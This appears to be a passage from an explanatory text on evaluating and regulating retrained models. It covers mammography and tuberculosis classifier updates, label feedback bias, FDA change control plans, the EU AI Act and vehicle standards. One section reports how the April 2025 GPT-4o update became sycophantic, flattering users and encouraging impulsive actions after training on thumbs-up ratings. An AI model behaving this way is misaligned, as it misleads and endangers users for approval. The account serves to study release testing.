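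*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that alert rates revealed a problem a large test had missed. The researchers first tested Google's mammography classifier on stored images from 115,973 women screened in Britain in 2015 and 2016, using 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. The classifier would have recalled 6.5% of the women for further examination, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader.

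Kelly and colleagues ran the classifier in shadow mode at 12 sites in London, so its outputs had no effect on anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, well above the target. After about two weeks, they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The classifier still ranked images about as accurately as before. The researchers attribute the high rates to differences between the 2016 data used to set the threshold and the women screened in 2023.

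The classifier had not changed, so this was drift, but the same monitoring would work after an update. The case shows a limit of testing on stored data, since a larger sample from 2016 would not have revealed how women's images would score in 2023.

Alert rates are noisy in small groups. In the last four weeks, the first service screened about 470 women a week. With a true recall rate of 6.7%, chance alone would produce weekly rates from about 4.4% to 9.0%, so a real rise of two percentage points could easily go unnoticed for a week. Tracking missed cancers would be harder still, since the study's data from that service included only 23 cancers in about six weeks.

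Like accuracy, the alert rate can stay steady while many individual decisions change, because the changes can cancel out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, another mammography classifier, on 117,709 examinations from Norway. Transpara rates each examination from 1 to 10, and in a Swedish trial, two radiologists instead of one read the examinations with the top rating. In the Norwegian examinations, the share with the top rating rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The table shows the results for women with cancer. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, which screening had missed or which were not yet visible at screening.

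| Type of cancer | Top rating, old version | Top rating, new version | Gained it | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The update was a clear improvement for cancers found at screening. For interval cancers, the number with the top rating hardly changed, but nearly a quarter of the women gained or lost that rating. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that a newer version gave some cancers lower ratings. In three of the 11 cancers found at screening that lost the top rating, both radiologists had seen at least intermediate signs of malignancy.

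A team can find such changes in live use by keeping the incumbent running in the background after the release and comparing its decisions with the candidate's. The comparison also helps to separate drift from a behaviour shift. If the alert rates of both versions rise together, the inputs have probably changed. If only the candidate's rate rises, the two versions are responding differently to the same inputs, and a person can examine the disagreements, as in the disagreement audit. Running both versions roughly doubles the computing needed, and comparing them cannot reveal errors that both make.

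### An update to tuberculosis screening software

Many tuberculosis programmes use software to score chest X-rays, and only people whose X-rays score above a threshold get a laboratory test. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) evaluates two versions of one such classifier on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. Laboratory tests had found tuberculosis in 280 of them.

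The newer version ranked patients slightly better, raising AUC from 0.76 to 0.78. But it also gave higher scores to people whether or not they had the disease, and the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. The table shows what would happen if a programme kept its old threshold of 0.217 or chose a new one.

| | Old version at 0.217 | New version at 0.217 | New version at 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent for a test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |
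| Tuberculosis cases found, of 280 | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| Healthy people cleared | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

With the old threshold, the update would increase testing by 36.4%. The 570 extra tests would find 17 more cases, or one for every 34 tests, compared with one for every six with the old version. With the new threshold, testing would rise by only 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The programme would then gain almost nothing from the better AUC, because the improvement came mostly at thresholds too high for screening.

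A rollback would create the opposite risk. The old version missed 26.4% of the cases at a threshold of 0.50, so a clinic that restored it but left the threshold at 0.480 would miss about a quarter of its patients with tuberculosis, compared with a tenth before the update.

Other updates have shifted scores differently. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two products on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. To find 90% of cases after an update, users of CAD4TB had to lower their threshold from 62 to 50, while users of qXR only had to lower theirs from 61 to 60. So a team cannot assume that an update will keep scores on the same scale or raise them.

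The test missing in this case would take little effort. A programme could run both versions on a few hundred stored X-rays and see the rise in alerts without any labels. It could also set a temporary threshold that keeps the alert rate the same, which would be close to 0.480 in this dataset, but it would need laboratory results to confirm that the threshold finds enough cases. Codlin and colleagues report that developers have given users little guidance on what changes between versions, and that programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel.

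The study used stored images, so it did not record an actual surge in testing at a clinic. The size of the increase may also differ in practice. The programme had screened 30,135 people but sent only 3,231 for a laboratory test, most of them because a radiologist had seen signs of tuberculosis, so the dataset included few people with normal X-rays.

### How decisions affect later data

A classifier's decisions can cause a similar gap by affecting which correct labels a team learns. Suppose a spam filter quarantines 200 legitimate messages, and staff release 10 of them. If the server labels the rest as spam, 190 wrong labels enter the training data and train the next version to repeat the mistake. If the test data includes the same labels, a candidate that delivers all 200 messages will appear to have made 190 new errors.

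In medical screening, the usual problem is missing labels. People whom the classifier flags get a definitive test, but most of the others do not. If $TP$ is the number of sick people it flags, $FN$ the number it misses, and $v$ the share of unflagged people who get tested anyway, then

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + v\,FN}$$

Suppose the classifier flags 80 of 100 sick people, and 10% of unflagged people get tested. The clinic will learn of only two of the 20 missed cases, so measured sensitivity will be 98% when the true figure is 80%. A comparison between versions will also favour the incumbent, because if a candidate flags the other 18 patients, nobody will have test results showing that it was right.

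*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews tuberculosis screening studies in which the results depended on how researchers determined who had the disease. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers handled people without a definitive result. The classifier's apparent accuracy also changed considerably. In a group of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, one routine laboratory test found only 7 of 23 cases. More than 30% of those with a high score and a negative first test were later found to have the disease, so a team that relied on the first test would have counted many correct alerts as false alarms.

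Missing laboratory results can affect the choice of a threshold. In a project in the Philippines, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. But most people below the threshold had not had a laboratory test, so the project team could not establish how many cases were being missed.

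These studies measured how much evaluation was distorted, not the effect of retraining on the results. But retraining on the same labels would teach a classifier that the missed patients, and some of the sick patients it had flagged, were healthy.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing everyone during validation, or testing a random sample of unflagged people and giving each result more weight. In the example above, the two missed cases in the 10% sample would count ten times each, which brings measured sensitivity back to 80%. The administrator of a spam filter could similarly have a person label a random 1% of quarantined messages and leave the unchecked ones out of the training data. If the system also records which version made each decision, then after a rollback the administrator can find and remove any labels that came from the faulty version.

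### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reactions to a model's outputs can also enter training directly, as they did in an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

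OpenAI trains such models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

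An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a new signal rates them at 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{new}}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the new signal. At $w = 0.2$, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If a second new signal has the same preferences and also gets a weight of 0.2, the combined weight is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70. A team that tested each signal separately would have found nothing wrong.

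Developers often bundle several changes into one update. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes an update that changed a classifier's architecture, its training data and the types of finding it reported. Google recommends small, self-contained releases, which are easier to roll back. Releasing the GPT-4o changes one at a time would not have been enough if OpenAI had eventually released them all, but OpenAI might have noticed the trend earlier.

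Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

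The A/B test was in effect a limited release, but it relied on measures such as ratings and preferences, which are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to optimise. If users prefer flattery, testing the model with more users only increases confidence in a misleading result.

OpenAI began the wider release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the release took only a day, most of the monitoring took place after the update had reached everyone.

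In its account that May, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when user tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers.

The failure occurred because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled a warning that the model seemed slightly off. The limits of testing mattered less, because staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were already researching related problems. An impression like this is hard to weigh against favourable figures, but OpenAI could have turned it into a metamorphic test before the release. It could have asked the old and new versions the same factual questions on behalf of users with opposite opinions, and counted how often the answer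 changed to suit the user.

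## What regulators require when a model is retrained

Many medical devices need a regulator's permission before they can be sold, and retraining the model inside one may take it beyond what the regulator reviewed. Requiring a new review for every retraining would lead companies to leave poor models in use for longer, but without any new reviews, a series of updates could turn the approved product into one that no regulator had examined. US and EU law both offer a compromise, in which a company describes its future changes in advance.

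### The US change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to send the FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

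The first such plans appeared in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law at the end of 2022. They are optional, as agency staff explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out what a plan should contain. The first part, a description of the modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen, and states whether every customer will get the same version. The agency recommends that a plan include a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A typical change is retraining on new data of the same kind. A plan can also cover new equipment or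 better performance for a particular group of patients, but the device must keep its intended use.

The second part is the modification protocol, which has four components. The FDA suggests questions for each.

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out | One of the suggested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect, label and separate training, tuning and test data | If it reuses test data, how will it stop developers from learning too much about them? |
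| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | How will it limit overfitting? |
| Evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Which challenging cases outside the norm will it test? |
| Updating | How it will install, announce and monitor the new version | Does it have criteria for a rollback? |

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update.

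The FDA recommends comparing each candidate with both the original device and the last modified version. This limits bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. However, a series of slightly worse versions could still pass both comparisons and undo every improvement since the original, unless the manufacturer also compares each candidate with the best version so far.

### One retraining under a plan

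The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical patient monitor for intensive care. A model analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. To be accepted, the retrained model must significantly lower the false alarm rate and keep sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

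The agency gives no figures, so suppose the margin is two percentage points and the test data contain 1,000 independent episodes of instability. The original detects 900 of them. The candidate detects 895, because it misses 25 that the original caught and catches 20 that the original missed. The change in sensitivity is −0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.67, and the lower limit is

$$-0.5 - 1.645 \times 0.67 = -1.6$$

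That is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the candidate without a new submission. It documents the change, updates the labelling and informs users. The 25 newly missed episodes do not block the release, even though each could be an emergency.

Now suppose the candidate misses 30 episodes that the original caught, and still catches 20 new ones. The measured loss is one point, but the lower limit is −2.2, so the candidate fails. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording such a failure and not making the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, as a corrupted data file might be.

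The manufacturer could train another candidate, but reusing the same 1,000 episodes to test it would carry risks that the agency's own researchers have measured. Widening the margin to three points would change the plan, which generally requires a new submission. Releasing the failed candidate would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the government could seize it.

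In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The requirement in this scenario depends on the advertised claim, but an earlier alarm would change nurses' work whether or not the label mentioned it.

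The method of testing matters as much as the type of change. In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains its software for recommending ventilator settings to cover a group of patients named in the plan. The manufacturer has to establish the correct answers in a different way than the plan described, so it needs a new submission even though it had planned the change.

The FDA also describes a rule that limits how far unreviewed changes can spread. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. Manufacturers can use a modified version for the comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

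### The 2026 proposal for generative AI

A change control plan works best when a device has a well-defined output, such as an alarm. Generative devices, by contrast, accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar ones, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one narrow language model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

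In August 2026 the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for views on how to regulate these devices. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything it discusses.

The main idea is to evaluate a device somewhat as medical authorities evaluate a doctor. The manufacturer would first run benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and robustness, then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example in a shadow run. According to Innolitics, the robustness tests would include repeated runs, paraphrased questions and reordered inputs, similar to metamorphic tests. After a change, the manufacturer would rerun the benchmarks and compare the results with the original ones. A change control plan is one way the agency might authorise such changes.

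The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version in one population, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the agency would make this trade, since it has suggested similar ones before and been reluctant to make them. Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria.

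Monitoring is well suited to detecting drift, which no test before release can measure. It is a poor substitute for testing when failures are rare, because reviewers can check several thousand outputs without seeing one, and patients are at risk in the meantime.

Many medical devices that use generative AI rely on another company's model, which that company may update without involving the device manufacturer. Covington notes that the FDA wants suggestions for detecting such updates, including contracts and technical controls. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night. This could reveal changes in the model's answers to the test questions, but it would miss changes that affect only other inputs. A contract that fixes the model version would prevent these updates, at least until the supplier withdraws that version.

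The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, supports sorting devices by how independently they act and how harmful a wrong answer would be. But it wants objective criteria, and warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead manufacturers to design around them. It also prefers testing specific clinical tasks to judging general "competency".

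An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices in use drew similarly divided responses. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while industry groups opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much new law the ideas would need. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* describes changes to the statute as almost certainly necessary. Lenz thinks the proposals for development and review before sale fit existing processes, and that only the controls after sale may need new powers. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks this could take months or years.

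### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more than medicine. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices, but not to ordinary spam filters. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after any substantial modification.

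Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A lender that documents a monthly retraining procedure and its performance limits could therefore keep retraining within those limits without a new assessment.

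This resembles the US plan, but for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The lender would decide what to include in its documentation and whether an unplanned retraining had affected compliance. For a medical device, an outside body often has to be involved.

The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk requirements, which include the rules on modification, were originally due in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Providers should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

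The Act requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds the provider has set in advance. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. If the system keeps learning, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as when a spam filter's quarantine decisions become training labels. But the Act does not explicitly require the provider to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine where their outputs differ.

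### Road vehicles

After regulators approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer may update its software. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires the manufacturer to assess whether each update affects an approved system. This assessment is a form of change impact analysis, which is much less useful for a retrained network than for an edited software rule.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, deals with this more directly. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024. In 2026 it is still a publicly available specification, a provisional document that the organisation must convert or withdraw within six years of publication. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

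Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer builds an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety requirement to evidence. The evidence covers the training data, the tests and the vehicle's behaviour in use. Retraining the network invalidates some of this evidence, so the manufacturer must decide which parts of the argument still hold and which tests to repeat.

The specification builds on an older standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. That standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers then search for unknown hazardous scenarios and try to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For an obstacle detector, such a scenario might be a person in an unusual costume crossing a flooded road, which a random sample of ordinary driving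 is unlikely to include.

### Changed predictions and distant inputs

All three sets of rules rely on performance over many cases. They differ more in how they treat particular groups and unfamiliar inputs.

| Rules | Groups | Individual changed predictions | Distant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | High-risk groups of patients | A suggested question about rerunning old patient data | A suggested question about challenging cases |
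| EU AI Act | Specific groups, where appropriate | No explicit comparison between versions | A general requirement for robustness |
| ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 | Driving conditions and types of road user | Left to the manufacturer's safety argument | A search for unknown hazardous scenarios |

The FDA comes closest to asking about individual predictions. It suggests that manufacturers who can rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model state whether they will do so and whether patients and users will get the new results. It also asks about a plan to tell patients and users when an update changes a result in a clinically meaningful way. In the Norwegian comparison of two mammography classifiers, such a rerun would have flagged the 35 women with cancer who lost the top rating.

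However, this is one of several dozen example questions, and the agency notes that not all of them apply to every device. It concerns what to tell people about an update and does not make release depend on how many results changed. The patient monitor could therefore meet the requirements in its plan without anyone counting the 25 newly missed episodes.

Counting negative flips would take almost no extra work. The manufacturer already has to compare the candidate with earlier versions, and if it runs every version on the same test data, it can report the flips for each group of patients. It could also set a limit in the plan on the new errors that clinicians judge most harmful.

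For inputs very different from those the model usually receives, the patient monitor's plan could list a few dangerous situations, such as a sensor coming loose during a cardiac arrest, and specify the acceptable responses. It could also require the manufacturer to test every candidate model on these situations.
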